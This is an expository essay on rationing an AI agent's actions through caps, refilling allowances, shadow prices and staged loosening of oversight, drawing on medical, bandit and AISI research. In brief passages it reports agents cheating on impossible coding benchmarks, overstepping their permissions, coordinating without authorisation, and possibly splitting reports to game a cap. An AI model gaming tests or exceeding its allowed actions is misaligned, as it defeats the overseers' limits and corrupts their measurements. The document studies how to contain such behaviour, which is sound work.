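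Expected harm can also be too uncertain to be much use as a charge. Say the company thinks a 50,000-point disaster could follow one action in 1,000, one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, all equally likely. The expected harm is then 18.5 points per action, more than the gain from even a type A action, so a charge would stop the agent altogether and the company would never find out which rate was right. With a cap of 100 a day, used on type A, the agent makes 3,000 changes in a month. If no disaster happens, the expected harm falls to about 3.8 points per action, and types A and B are worth acting on. But the chance of at least one disaster in that month is about 41%, so a company should try this only if it could survive one.

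Errors that share a cause are another reason for a cap, but only if harm rises steeply with the number of errors. If 1% of changes go wrong independently, 300 changes a day lead to about three errors a day. If all 300 go wrong together on 1% of days, the average is also three a day, so a charge based on the average would be the same. But staff can correct three tariffs in a morning, while 300 angry customers may block the helpline for a week. Weitzman's example of a point where harm rises steeply is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

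A program that judges actions one at a time can also easily miss steep harm. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) studies groups of agents whose irreversible actions add up. Checks on single actions approved every action, but the agents together exceeded the risk limit by up to 48 times. A shared account, charged before each action took effect, kept the total risk within the limit in every run where the charges were correct. The paper leaves open how to set those charges when the risks depend on one another.

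Limited review capacity is probably the most practical reason for a cap. *Beyond Code Generation* cites figures from Google, where the author of an average code change spends about 60 minutes getting it through review. It also cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 sessions with coding agents, in which only 44% of the code the agents produced made it into what users finally saved. If an agent makes 320 changes a day and the staff can check 300, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 30 days it reaches 600, and each new change waits two days for a check. The paper favors varying the depth of review with the risk over having a person read everything. This would let the staff handle more changes, but their capacity would still be limited.

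A delay in checking matters because faults cause damage until someone finds them. Suppose an update causes the agent to get every account change wrong, and the staff notice after 8 hours. If the agent spaces its 300 daily changes evenly, it will have made 100 wrong ones. If the company limits only the daily total, the agent may have made all 300, or 600 if the count resets at midnight during those 8 hours.

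The company can also use this calculation to choose the cap. If it can repair 60 accounts without much trouble and needs 8 hours to notice a fault, the agent should make at most 7.5 changes an hour, or 180 a day. If better monitoring shortens the delay to 2 hours, the same 60 repairs allow 30 changes an hour, or 720 a day, which is more than the agent needs. The same calculation applies to spending. The looping agents described by Ye and Tan spent about $4,300 a day for eleven days. A limit of $200 a day would have kept the bill to $2,200, even if nobody had noticed sooner.

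### Working back from a tolerable risk

A company could decide how much harm it will tolerate and derive the cap from that. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Policy learning under constraint*, develop treatment rules for medicine that limit the probability of an adverse event instead of the number of people treated. With $\Delta\nu(w)$ for how much treatment raises that probability, the constraint is

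$$\mathbb{E}[d(W)\,\Delta\nu(W)] \le \alpha.$$

This is a weighted cap with risk as the weight. Suppose that acting raises the chance of a wrong account by 2 percentage points for type A and by 1 point for types B and C, and the company accepts four extra wrong accounts a day. Acting on every type A and type B report uses up this allowance exactly, so the cap is 300. If the company accepts only three, the agent does best to act on all 200 type B reports and half of the type A reports, because type B gains more per unit of risk. The total gain is then 1,400 points. An agent that ranked reports by gain alone would reach three wrong accounts after 200 actions and gain 1,300 points.

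The method assumes that treatment never makes the adverse event less likely. This might not hold for an agent that makes fewer mistakes than staff on some types of fault. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues have tried the method only on simulated data. Like any method of this kind, it needs somebody to record adverse events.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, derives a limit for a single task, on how often an agent may retry. Each attempt can end the run in one of three ways: the agent finishes the task, stops safely, or does something outside its permission. If $e$ is the chance per attempt of the last of these, $h$ the chance per attempt that the run ends in any way, and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated risk for the whole run, the largest number of attempts is

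$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1 - \varepsilon h/e)}{\ln(1 - h)} \right\rfloor.$$

Suppose that on each attempt an agent finishes with probability 10%, stops safely with probability 5% and oversteps with probability 0.1%. It can make up to eight attempts while keeping its total risk of overstepping within 0.5%. With no limit on attempts, the risk is only about 0.7%, because the agent nearly always finishes or stops safely first. If the task is impossible, the risk without a limit rises to about 2%, and if the agent also never stops, it will eventually overstep. Letting an agent give up therefore partly substitutes for limiting its retries. Bouke cites one benchmark of impossible coding tasks in which an option to abort reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

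A limit that looks strict for one task may not be strict for a whole day. If the agent works on 300 reports under this limit, each with an independent risk of just under 0.5%, it has about a 77% chance of overstepping at least once. The formula also assumes that the probabilities don't change between attempts or with the budget, which would be false for an agent that gets more reckless after repeated failures. Figures from developers suggest that one kind of overstepping, unauthorised coordination between agents, was about 47 times as common on tasks that agents never solved as on tasks they did. For now a company would have to measure the probabilities itself, because none of the 102 safety evaluations that Bouke checked reported everything needed to use the model.

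### What a larger budget buys

A cap worsens an agent's results only if the agent would have made good use of more actions. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited how often an agent could use each of its two tools, a web search and a page reader, while answering difficult questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% of the questions correctly with a limit of 10 uses per tool, 10.5% with a limit of 30, and 12.6% with a limit of 100. Even with 100 searches available, the agent made only about 14 on average, so it rarely reached the higher limits. When the researchers showed the agent how much of its budget remained, it answered 12.8% correctly with a limit of 10, at about two-thirds of the cost of the run with a limit of 100. At a limit of 100, the display raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%, with a margin of 1.2 points either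 way on each figure. A more elaborate method, in which the agent planned how to use its budget and checked its answers, reached 24.6% with the same limit of 100, a much bigger improvement than any change in the limit produced.

In cybersecurity tests, the size of the budget matters much more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed models up to 50 million tokens per task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were out of reach until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Halving the larger budget would then lower the success rate by only about 5 points, and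 bringing it back down to 5% would take a 96% cut. A token cap can therefore save a lot of money with a small loss in performance, but it is a weak way to hold back a dangerous ability.

A fixed token cap also gets weaker over time. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares models on a simulated 32-step attack with a budget of 10 million tokens. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Newer models also gain more from a bigger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measures how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. A company that sets a token cap for safety would have to test it again with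 every new model.

Other kinds of work respond very differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets than usual on five tests.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
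| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two coding tests start from large budgets, so it isn't surprising that increasing them helps little. HealthBench starts from a tiny budget and still gains almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code. If that is right, the phone company's agent could use a generous token budget on faults where a line test shows whether the repair worked, but would waste it on billing disputes. In security work, the benefit may also depend on whether the agent is attacking or defending. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger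 budgets raised success on an offensive security test but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive one.

When money is the main concern, the budget per task can be set to minimize the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI describes this method, which comes from the security company Irregular. The cost per success is high for very small budgets because hardly any attempts succeed, and it rises again for very large ones because the agent keeps spending on runs that have already gone wrong.

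### Raising the cap or improving the ranking

A company that wants more from its agent can let it act more often or choose the occasions better. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares these two options for social programmes such as tutoring and cash transfers. His prediction-access ratio is the improvement from treating slightly more people divided by the improvement from slightly better predictions. If gains follow a normal distribution, the predictions explain a share $\gamma^2$ of their variance, and the programme reaches a share $\alpha$ of the population, the ratio is

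$$\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}.$$

Perdomo argues that helping two people is better than carefully identifying the one who would benefit most. For example, a programme that reaches 2% of people, with predictions that explain 4% of the variance, has a ratio of $\sqrt{0.04}/0.02 = 10$. Reaching more people is the better investment unless it costs more than ten times as much as a comparable improvement in prediction. With the same figures, a similar model for yes-or-no outcomes gives a ratio of about 58.

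He limits this conclusion to programmes that mostly help the people they reach, and an AI system capped for its risk doesn't fit that description well. Suppose the phone company has a cap of 200 and a mediocre ranking, which achieves half of the improvement a perfect ranking would make over a lottery. It gains 880 points a day. Raising the cap to 300 with the same ranking would add 365 points, while perfecting the ranking with the same cap would add 420. But if each action also does 3 points of harm that the estimates leave out, the 100 extra actions do 300 points of harm, and the higher cap adds only 65. The better ranking still adds 420, because it requires no more actions. A company that worries about hidden harm should usually improve its ranking first.

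### Loosening the cap in stages

The limit can change over time. Suppose a health authority lets an AI system prescribe acne creams and loosens oversight in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The first stage is a good way to gather evidence, because the physician sees the system's mistakes before they reach a patient. But even if the physician finds no serious mistakes among 100 patients, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as 3%. With two serious mistakes, it could be as high as about 6%. Moving to the second stage should therefore depend on what the physician had to correct as well as on the number of patients. It should also depend on whether a physician can still correct a mistake several days later, which is probably true of most acne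 creams but not of every drug.

After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be 0.6%. The weekly sample then has to catch anything that gets worse. If 1% of all prescriptions are bad, a physician who checks 20 a week has only an 18% chance of finding a bad one in a given week, and needs about 15 weeks to be 95% sure of finding at least one. So the last stage is safe only if a problem can go unnoticed for several months without doing much damage and someone other than the system picks the sample.

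The phone company could raise its cap on the same principle. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that the agent will average no more than three errors a day at the new cap. It then needs at least as many consecutive error-free changes as the new cap allows in a day. To go from 100 changes a day to 300, it needs 300 error-free changes, which take three days at the old cap. But if it can accept an average of only three serious errors a year, it needs a year's worth of changes at the new cap without a serious error. That is about 110,000 changes, which would take three years at 100 a day. Raising the cap in stages therefore works well for common mistakes but is very slow for rare ones. The company would do better to prevent the rare ones by taking away the tools that make them possible.

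The actions a higher cap adds also have to be worth their risk. Going from 300 to 700 adds only type C reports, which gain 2 points each, so besides a clean record, the company needs reason to think that the hidden harm is below 2 points per action. The staff also have to be able to check the extra changes. If the company replaces the model behind its agent, it should go back at least one stage, because the clean record came from the old model.

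## Spreading the cap over time

On the day of the storm, the phone company's agent used up its actions too early, because a fixed cutoff doesn't adjust for how many actions remain or how much of the day is left. The agent has to decide on each report before it sees the next.

### Working backwards to a moving cutoff

Suppose the agent has one action left and three more reports will arrive. Each report's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent learns it only when the report comes in. The best rule is easiest to find by starting at the end. After the last report an unused action is worth nothing, so the agent should act on any gain above 0, and it can expect 0.5. With two reports left, acting now means giving up that expected 0.5, so the agent should act only if the gain is higher than that. Half the time it is, and then it averages 0.75. The rest of the time the agent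 waits and gets 0.5 on average. An action with two reports to come is therefore worth

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.75 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5 = 0.625,$$

and this is the cutoff when three reports are left.

An agent that follows these cutoffs (0.625, then 0.5, then 0) gains about 0.70 on average. It would average 0.5 if it always acted on the first report, and 0.66 if it used the best fixed cutoff, about 0.46. If it could see all three gains in advance, it would average 0.75.

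The same reasoning works for any number of actions. Write $V(n, k)$ for the expected total gain with $n$ occasions and $k$ actions left. The agent should act on the current case if

$$B(w) > V(n-1, k) - V(n-1, k-1).$$

The right-hand side is the value the action would add if the agent saved it for later, so it is the shadow price of the cap, recalculated before every decision. If the agent has two actions for three reports instead of one, the first cutoff drops from 0.625 to 0.375. The cutoff falls as reports pass without an action and rises when the agent uses one.

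Statisticians solve multi-stage treatment rules in the same backward order. In *Balancing utility and cost in dynamic treatment regimes*, Chen and Zhang (2025) work back from the last treatment to the first and also decide which medical tests are worth paying for. In their method, the known cost of a treatment becomes a constant threshold that the gain must exceed. Under a shared cap the threshold can't be constant, because it depends on what everyone else has already used. Caniglia, Murray and colleagues (2021) estimate treatment strategies over time for health systems that are short of money, medication or monitoring capacity, which is closer to the problem here.

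The phone company could quickly calculate $V$ for every combination of 1,000 reports and 200 actions, but only if it knew how many reports were coming and of what types. *Uniformly bounded regret in the multi-secretary problem* (2017) studies a simpler policy. The title refers to a puzzle in which an employer interviews candidates one by one and must accept or reject each on the spot. The policy divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining periods and compares the result with fixed thresholds. When gains take only a few values, as at the phone company, the policy's expected loss stays below a fixed bound however long the sequence is.

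The phone company could replace $\kappa$ with this ratio in the formula for the cutoff and the coin toss. If 80 actions remain at midday and the company expects 500 more reports, the ratio is 0.16, and the agent acts on all type A reports and 30% of type B. If only 40 actions remain, the ratio is 0.08, which is less than the usual share of type A reports, so the agent stops acting on type B. On the day of the storm, with reports spread evenly through the day, this happens shortly before the halfway point. The agent earns about 1,520 points that day, compared with 1,430 for the fixed cutoff and 1,600 for an agent that saved every action for type A. The rule recovers about half of the loss even though it still uses the forecast for an ordinary afternoon. It would recover more if the company also updated that forecast.

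### HeartSteps: a budget for an unknown number of moments

HeartSteps is an app that encourages people to be more active, partly by sending messages that suggest standing up or moving around. In *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*, Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) examined how well the app kept to a budget of 1.5 such messages a day on average for users recently diagnosed with high blood pressure. Every five minutes during a twelve-hour day, the app checked whether the user was eligible for a message. Among other things, the user had to have taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes and received no notification in the past hour. If the user was eligible, the app decided at random whether to send a message.

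The researchers also wanted the messages spread evenly over the eligible moments. Otherwise they might have had too few messages from some situations, such as times when the user was stressed, to estimate the effect there. If the software knew that a four-hour block would contain 20 eligible moments, it could send a message at each with probability $0.5/20 = 0.025$, and three such blocks would make 1.5 messages a day. But nobody knows in advance how long a person will sit still. The algorithm, which Liao, Dempsey and colleagues published in 2018, therefore estimates how many eligible moments are still to come and sets the probability to

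$$p_t = \frac{N - \sum_{s<t} p_s}{1 + \hat g_t}.$$

Here $N$ is the budget for the block, the sum covers the earlier eligible moments in the block, and $\hat g_t$ is the estimated number of eligible moments after this one. The probability is the remaining budget divided by the expected number of remaining moments. The formula subtracts the earlier probabilities, whether or not they led to a message, so it limits the average number of messages, not the actual number. To keep to a hard cap, a program would have to subtract the number of actions already taken.

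The evaluation covers 82 people and 166,742 eligible moments. The software sent an average of 1.486 messages a day, with a 95% interval of 1.365 to 1.607, so it met the target across the whole group. It met the target less closely for individuals. People who walked at least 7,500 steps a day got about 1.1 messages. Less active people who sat for eight hours or more got 2.0, and the rest got 1.4.

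These misses are partly due to a correction for another error. The estimates of the remaining moments were too high, typically by about three in blocks that had only seven or eight eligible moments. If a block has eight and the estimate is always three too high, the formula uses only 8/11 of its budget and sends 0.36 messages instead of 0.5. The researchers had tuned the algorithm on data from an earlier version of HeartSteps, and the best setting for $N$ was 1.8, although the target was 0.5. This setting brought the average to the target. But when a person sat still for most of a block, the software had more chances to use up the 1.8 and sent too many messages. The study used the same settings for everyone throughout. Meng and colleagues suggest using different settings for more and less active people, and adjusting them to how much each person sat still over the previous five days.

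A different problem came from a programming error that converted time zones wrongly for some users, mostly in the last block of the day. The software then had no valid estimate of how many moments remained, so it used its lowest permitted probability, 0.005, and sent almost nothing. The evaluation leaves out the worst affected blocks, 5.4% of the total, so the average of 1.486 describes the algorithm when it mostly worked as intended. It was lucky that the software fell back on the minimum, because at the maximum, 0.2, eight eligible moments would have meant about 1.6 messages in a block, three times the target. An agent that can't tell how much of its budget remains should likewise act as if almost none is left.

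### Learning the gains while using up the budget

HeartSteps spread its messages without trying to pick the moments when they would help most. A company that wants to pick those moments, but doesn't yet know how much its actions help at each one, has to learn this from the same actions it is rationing. The usual model for learning by trial is the bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) adds budgets to this problem. Each choice brings a reward and uses some of one or more resources, and the game ends when any resource runs out.

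The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains the model with a shop that has limited stock and doesn't know what its customers would pay. If the shop tries too low a price, it learns something about demand but loses an item it could have sold for more. The phone company faces the same tradeoff when it tests its agent on type C instead of using the action on type B.

In ordinary bandit problems, the best plan is to find the best action and keep repeating it. With several budgets, a mixture of actions can be much better. Suppose a company has 100 units each of staff time and money. One action uses one unit of staff time, another uses one unit of money, and each gains 1 point. Repeating either action alone gains 100 points, while alternating between them gains 200. The algorithm therefore has to search among mixtures, which is a much larger task.

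One of the paper's two algorithms keeps a running price for each resource. It picks the action with the highest ratio of estimated reward to estimated cost at current prices, and it estimates both optimistically so that it tries unfamiliar actions often enough. It adjusts the prices according to how much of each resource the action used. The algorithm finds the shadow price by trial and error, so the company doesn't need to know it in advance.

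Badanidiyuru and colleagues also prove how much this learning can cost. Apart from constants and logarithms, the loss as a share of the best possible total is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\mathrm{OPT}}} + \sqrt{\frac{m}{B}},$$

where $m$ is the number of actions to choose from, $\mathrm{OPT}$ the best possible total and $B$ the smallest budget. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. With four actions to compare, the second term is 14% for a budget of 200 and 2.6% for a budget of 6,000, which is a month at the phone company. These figures aren't forecasts, but they suggest that a company with a tight cap should carry over what it learns from one day to the next.

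The model assumes that rewards and costs follow the same pattern throughout and that each outcome is visible before the next choice. Neither assumption fully holds for an agent whose developer updates it every few weeks and whose mistakes may not be noticed until the next bill arrives.

### Cases that change while they wait

In the examples so far, the agent cannot return to a case it passes over. Often, though, the same person can be treated next week instead and may be better or worse off by then. Restless bandits model this situation. The planner can act on at most $K$ people in each period, and each person's state can change whether or not the planner acts on them.

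The best choice can then be very different from the one that helps most right away. Suppose two mothers have stopped listening to a programme that sends health advice by phone. The first has a 30% chance each week of starting again by herself, and a call from a health worker would make her certain to start again. The second would never start again by herself, but a call would have a 60% chance of bringing her back. Once either mother starts again, she keeps listening. For the coming week, calling the first mother is slightly better, because it raises her chance of listening by 70 percentage points, compared with 60 for the second. Over 20 weeks, however, calling the first adds about 2.3 weeks of listening, while calling the second adds 12.

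For thousands of people, nobody can compute the best plan exactly in a reasonable time. The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in 1988. Imagine paying the planner a subsidy $\lambda$ for every period in which it leaves a person alone. The Whittle index of a person in state $s$ is the smallest subsidy that makes the planner indifferent between acting and waiting:

$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s, \text{wait}) = Q_\lambda(s, \text{act})\},$$

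where $Q_\lambda$ is the expected total from that choice onwards, including later periods and subsidies. The planner then acts on the $K$ people with the highest index. The subsidy does the same job as the charge per treatment in the derivation of the fixed cutoff, because it lets the planner assess each person separately.

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) tested this method in India with ARMMAN, a charity that sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many gradually stop listening, and the charity has too few health workers to call them all. The researchers randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups. One group got no extra calls. In the second, health workers called women in the order they had enrolled, and in the third they called the women with the highest Whittle index. The second and third groups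 each got about 225 calls a week for seven weeks, enough to reach 20% of the women in each group. A woman counted as engaged in a week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds.

Calling women in order of enrolment prevented 101 weeks of lost engagement, compared with 622 for the Whittle index. The group without calls lost 1,944 weeks, so the index reduced the loss by 32.0% (p = 0.044) and enrolment order by 5.2% (p = 0.74). In the first week, the index sent every call to women who weren't engaged, while 36% of the calls in enrolment order went to women who were already listening. The direct comparison, which matters most for ranking the two methods, favours the index by 28.3%, but with a p-value of 0.098. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) reanalyses the trial with a less noisy method and raises the estimate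 for the index from 622 to 815 weeks.

A later trial with 9,000 women compared two ways of predicting how they would respond. The usual way is to train a model to predict behaviour as accurately as possible and then calculate the index. The other, decision-focused learning, trains the model directly on how well the resulting choice of calls would have worked on past data. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole project, reports both this trial and the earlier one.

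| Trial | How the health workers chose | Women per group | Calls per week | Reduction in lost engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Order of enrolment | about 7,670 | 225 | 5% |
| First | Whittle index | about 7,670 | 225 | 32% |
| Later | Whittle index, accurate predictions | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |
| Later | Whittle index, decision-focused | 3,000 | 300 | 31% |

The third row is a reason not to rely on the second. In the later trial, the index with ordinary predictions did much worse than in the first trial, although the health workers made more calls to far fewer women. The researchers had changed the prediction model in between, so much of the benefit may depend on details of the predictions. The index is also based on a model in which next week's engagement depends only on this week's engagement and on whether the woman gets a call. According to *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian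 World* (2023), data from the same programme deviate significantly from that assumption.

ARMMAN began using the system in April 2022, and it went on to serve more than 350,000 mothers. It is less clear whether the calls improve health. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, ran a trial with 34,453 women, each of whom could get at most one call. In the first two of its three cohorts, 30.6% of the women who got a call were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24.4% of similar women in the control group (p = 0.041). More of them could also give their baby's birth weight (p = 0.008). But the survey had more than 20 questions, so one or two of these results could be due to chance, and the third cohort showed no significant difference. The comparison may also favour the calls, because the women counted as called had all answered the health worker's call,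 while the control group includes women who might not have answered.

At the phone company, an agent following the index would choose faults that won't clear by themselves, even when another fault offers a slightly larger gain today. The usual model treats every case as independent, but reports waiting for staff are not, because they share a queue.

### Windows, refilling allowances and reserves

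A moving cutoff guides how the agent uses its budget, but the company still has to decide how to release that budget. This choice matters most when the agent uses its budget poorly. The simplest design is a fixed window, such as 200 actions a day with a reset at midnight. A refilling allowance adds actions gradually, such as 200 spread evenly over 24 hours, and lets the agent save unused actions, usually up to a limit. The table shows the maximum number of changes an agent could make under each design if something went wrong.

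| Design | In any 8 hours | In any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 200 per calendar day | 400 | 400 |
| 200 in any 24 hours | 200 | 200 |
| Refilling allowance, at most 25 stored | 91 | 225 |
| Refilling allowance with no storage limit, after ten days at half use | 1,066 | 1,200 |

A fixed window also encourages the agent to use up leftover actions at the end of the period. The last cutoff in the backward calculation was zero, because an action left unused at midnight expires. On a quiet day, the agent would therefore use its spare actions on type C even if the harm missing from the estimates exceeded the gain. To prevent this, the cutoff should never fall below the company's best guess at that missing harm, even if some of the cap goes unused. HeartSteps had a milder form of this problem. People whose eligible moments fell late in a four-hour block got more messages, because the software had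 a lot of budget left and predicted few further chances to use it.

Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks*, analyse a refilling allowance. If it grows by $c$ per round, the total cost $S(t)$ after $t$ rounds has to satisfy

$$S(t) \le ct \quad \text{for every } t,$$

so the agent can save but never borrow. One of their examples is a satellite that runs on solar power and stores the surplus in a battery. Methods designed for a total budget can break this constraint early on, since they may spend quickly at first and slow down later. An obvious remedy is to block any action that might break it. But then the agent tends to stay close to the limit and has to skip good cases when they come. The algorithm that Elumar and colleagues propose deliberately uses slightly less than its allowance, which leaves something in stock for expensive actions, and in simulations it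 earned considerably more than the obvious remedy.

Ranking is still necessary with a refilling allowance. On the day of the storm, an agent with the old fixed cutoff and nothing in stock would still gain only about 1,430 points, because it would keep using part of each hour's allowance on type B. But customers who call in the evening would have the same chance as those who call in the morning.

The limit on storage is harder to set than the refill rate. Without a limit, an agent that has saved for ten quiet days can make more than 1,000 changes in an afternoon. If the limit is very low, the stock is often full and new allowance is wasted, so the agent has the same reason to act on poor cases as it does just before midnight. Under the earlier limit of 60 repairs and 8 hours to notice a fault, the stock plus 8 hours of refill must not exceed 60. If the agent can store up to 20 actions, the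 refill rate has to drop from 7.5 actions an hour to 5.

A reserve guarantees that some actions are left for an emergency, which neither design does, but it can sacrifice many points on ordinary days. If the phone company holds back 50 of its 200 daily actions, it loses 250 points on every ordinary day, because those actions would have gone to type B reports at 5 points each. If an emergency comes one day in 50, each reserved action has to gain at least 250 points when the agent uses it to make up for that loss. Acting on a line that carries medical alarms might gain that much, but acting on an ordinary type A fault gains only 8 points. The company could release whatever is left at eight in the evening, but only about 33 type B reports come in after that, and the actions would be concentrated when few staff may be around to notice a mistake.

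A hospital can keep a bed free only by leaving it empty. The phone company has another option because it caps its agent's actions to limit risk, not because they are scarce. It can let the agent use all 200 actions and allow up to 50 more only if a member of staff approves them. This has no drawback on ordinary days, but it raises the agent's daily maximum to 250 actions. It also relies on staff having time to review requests during a storm, when they are busiest.

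## When the system's actions create or change later cases

The methods for spreading a cap over time assume that the company can forecast the coming reports and that the agent can't affect them. In the ARMMAN trials, a phone call could bring a mother back to the programme, but it didn't add another mother to the list. An agent that changes customers' accounts can create new reports, and this affects the ranking, the estimated gains and the size of the cap.

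### Four ways an action affects later occasions

An action can produce a follow-up case. Suppose the agent clears a fault by giving a customer's line faster settings, and the line then fails whenever it rains. The customer reports another fault within the week, so the company's log has two reports instead of one.

An action can also change which cases are eligible later. In HeartSteps, a message made the user ineligible for another for the next hour, and Meng and colleagues couldn't distinguish these periods from other periods of ineligibility in the stored data. Suppose the phone company doesn't let its agent change the same account twice in a day. If the agent acts on a type B report in the morning and the same customer reports a type A fault in the afternoon, the agent has to use its action on another type B report, for 5 points instead of 8. Type B reports then differ in value, and the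 agent should prefer those from customers who are unlikely to call again.

People may change their behaviour to be chosen or to avoid being chosen. Munro (2020), in *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents*, describes a promotion at Alibaba that targeted customers who had left a product in their cart for 24 hours. Customers then increasingly left products there that they might otherwise have bought immediately.

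Finally, the system can divide or bundle its work. If the agent opens a separate report for each symptom of a fault, 1,000 reports a day might become 2,000. A cap of 20% of reports would then rise from 200 actions to 400, while a fixed cap of 200 would stay the same. Under a fixed cap, the agent can fit in more work by merging a customer's two faults into one report. An agent with aims of its own might split or merge reports on purpose, but either could also result from how the software files them.

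Medical treatment can also create or change later cases. Curing one patient's infection can keep others from falling ill, and a scan may turn up a harmless abnormality that leads to more treatment. *Optimal regimes with limited resources* stresses that one patient's treatment on a waiting list depends on who else is waiting. Medicine and AI agents therefore differ in degree and in who causes the change. Most illness has causes outside the clinic, whereas an agent could create a good part of its own later work and then use its limited actions on that work, possibly before anyone has noticed.

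### Follow-up reports at the phone company

Suppose each action on a type A report leads, on average, to half a new type A report more than staff would have caused. A new report costs the company 8 points if it waits for staff. The true gain from acting on type A is then

$$8 - 0.5 \times 8 = 4,$$

which is less than the 5 points for type B. In general, the true gain is $B(w) - r(w)\,k$, where $r(w)$ is the expected number of extra reports and $k$ is the cost of each. With a cap of 200, the agent should now act on all type B reports and no type A reports, for 1,000 points a day.

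The gain is still 4 points per action if the agent acts on the follow-ups. It then avoids losing points to them, but it uses more actions, which cause further reports. Clearing one original fault takes two actions on average and gains 8 points in total.

The company would probably miss this if it tested its agent one report at a time. Suppose it randomly withholds the agent's action from some type A reports and compares the outcomes. It will find a difference of 8 points, which is correct for those reports. But a few days later, the follow-up enters the log as a new type A report, with no link to the earlier action, and is randomized separately. If the new report waits for staff, the company will even count the loss from that report as an effect of waiting.

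An agent that ranks reports by these estimates puts type A first. The table shows what happens under a cap of 200.

| | First day | Once the number of follow-ups has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Type A reports per day | 100 | 200 |
| Actions on type A | 100 | 200 |
| Actions on type B | 100 | 0 |
| Daily gain according to the log | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| True daily gain, counting follow-ups | 900 | 800 |

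The log improves by 300 points while the true gain falls by 100. The company will also conclude that it needs a higher cap. Without the agent, 100 type A reports arrive each day. With a cap of 100, 150 arrive, so 50 get no action. If the company raises the cap to 150, 175 arrive and 25 still get no action. With a cap of 200, the agent acts on every type A report but has no actions left for type B. To act on all of type A and half of type B, as on the first day, it would need 300 actions.

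The number of actions needed grows quickly with the number of follow-ups. If each action caused 0.9 new reports instead of 0.5, clearing the original 100 faults would take 1,000 actions a day. If each action caused one or more, no cap would be high enough to clear them all.

Actions can also prevent later cases, and single-report estimates undervalue actions that do. Suppose acting on a type C report repairs a street cabinet that several customers share, and so prevents half a type A report on average. The true gain is then 6 points instead of 2, so type C should come before type B.

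### How much extra work coding agents cause

The best evidence from deployed AI systems comes from software, because open-source projects keep a public record of every change. Developers and coding agents propose changes in pull requests, which become part of the project when someone merges them. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests by five coding agents in popular projects. Of the 4,505 with a full 30 days of records, 4.5% led to a later pull request that fixed them. The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of these fixes, so the agents' changes did create later cases for them to act on.

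People's changes also need fixes, so only the difference between the two rates counts as an effect of using an agent. Over a shared period, 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's changes led to a fix. That is a little over one extra fix per 100 changes, far below the half report per action at the phone company. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Nobody assigned the work at random, so agents and people may have had different kinds of tasks.

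*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found no clear increase in fixes after AI-written pull requests at a company that had told its developers to double their output. After a pull request labelled as AI-written, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a fix within a week than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Developers who used AI seem to have been busier in general. The study might still have missed a real effect, because it couldn't check whether a fix changed the same files as the earlier pull request.

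AI-generated code creates extra review work as well as fixes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code by people. A company that bases its cap on how much its staff can review should allow for these extra rounds. In *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026), a study of 33,596 pull requests by agents, 68% of the agents' references to their own earlier work were made to correct it, while people mostly referred to agents' work to build on it.

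### People who change their behaviour to be chosen

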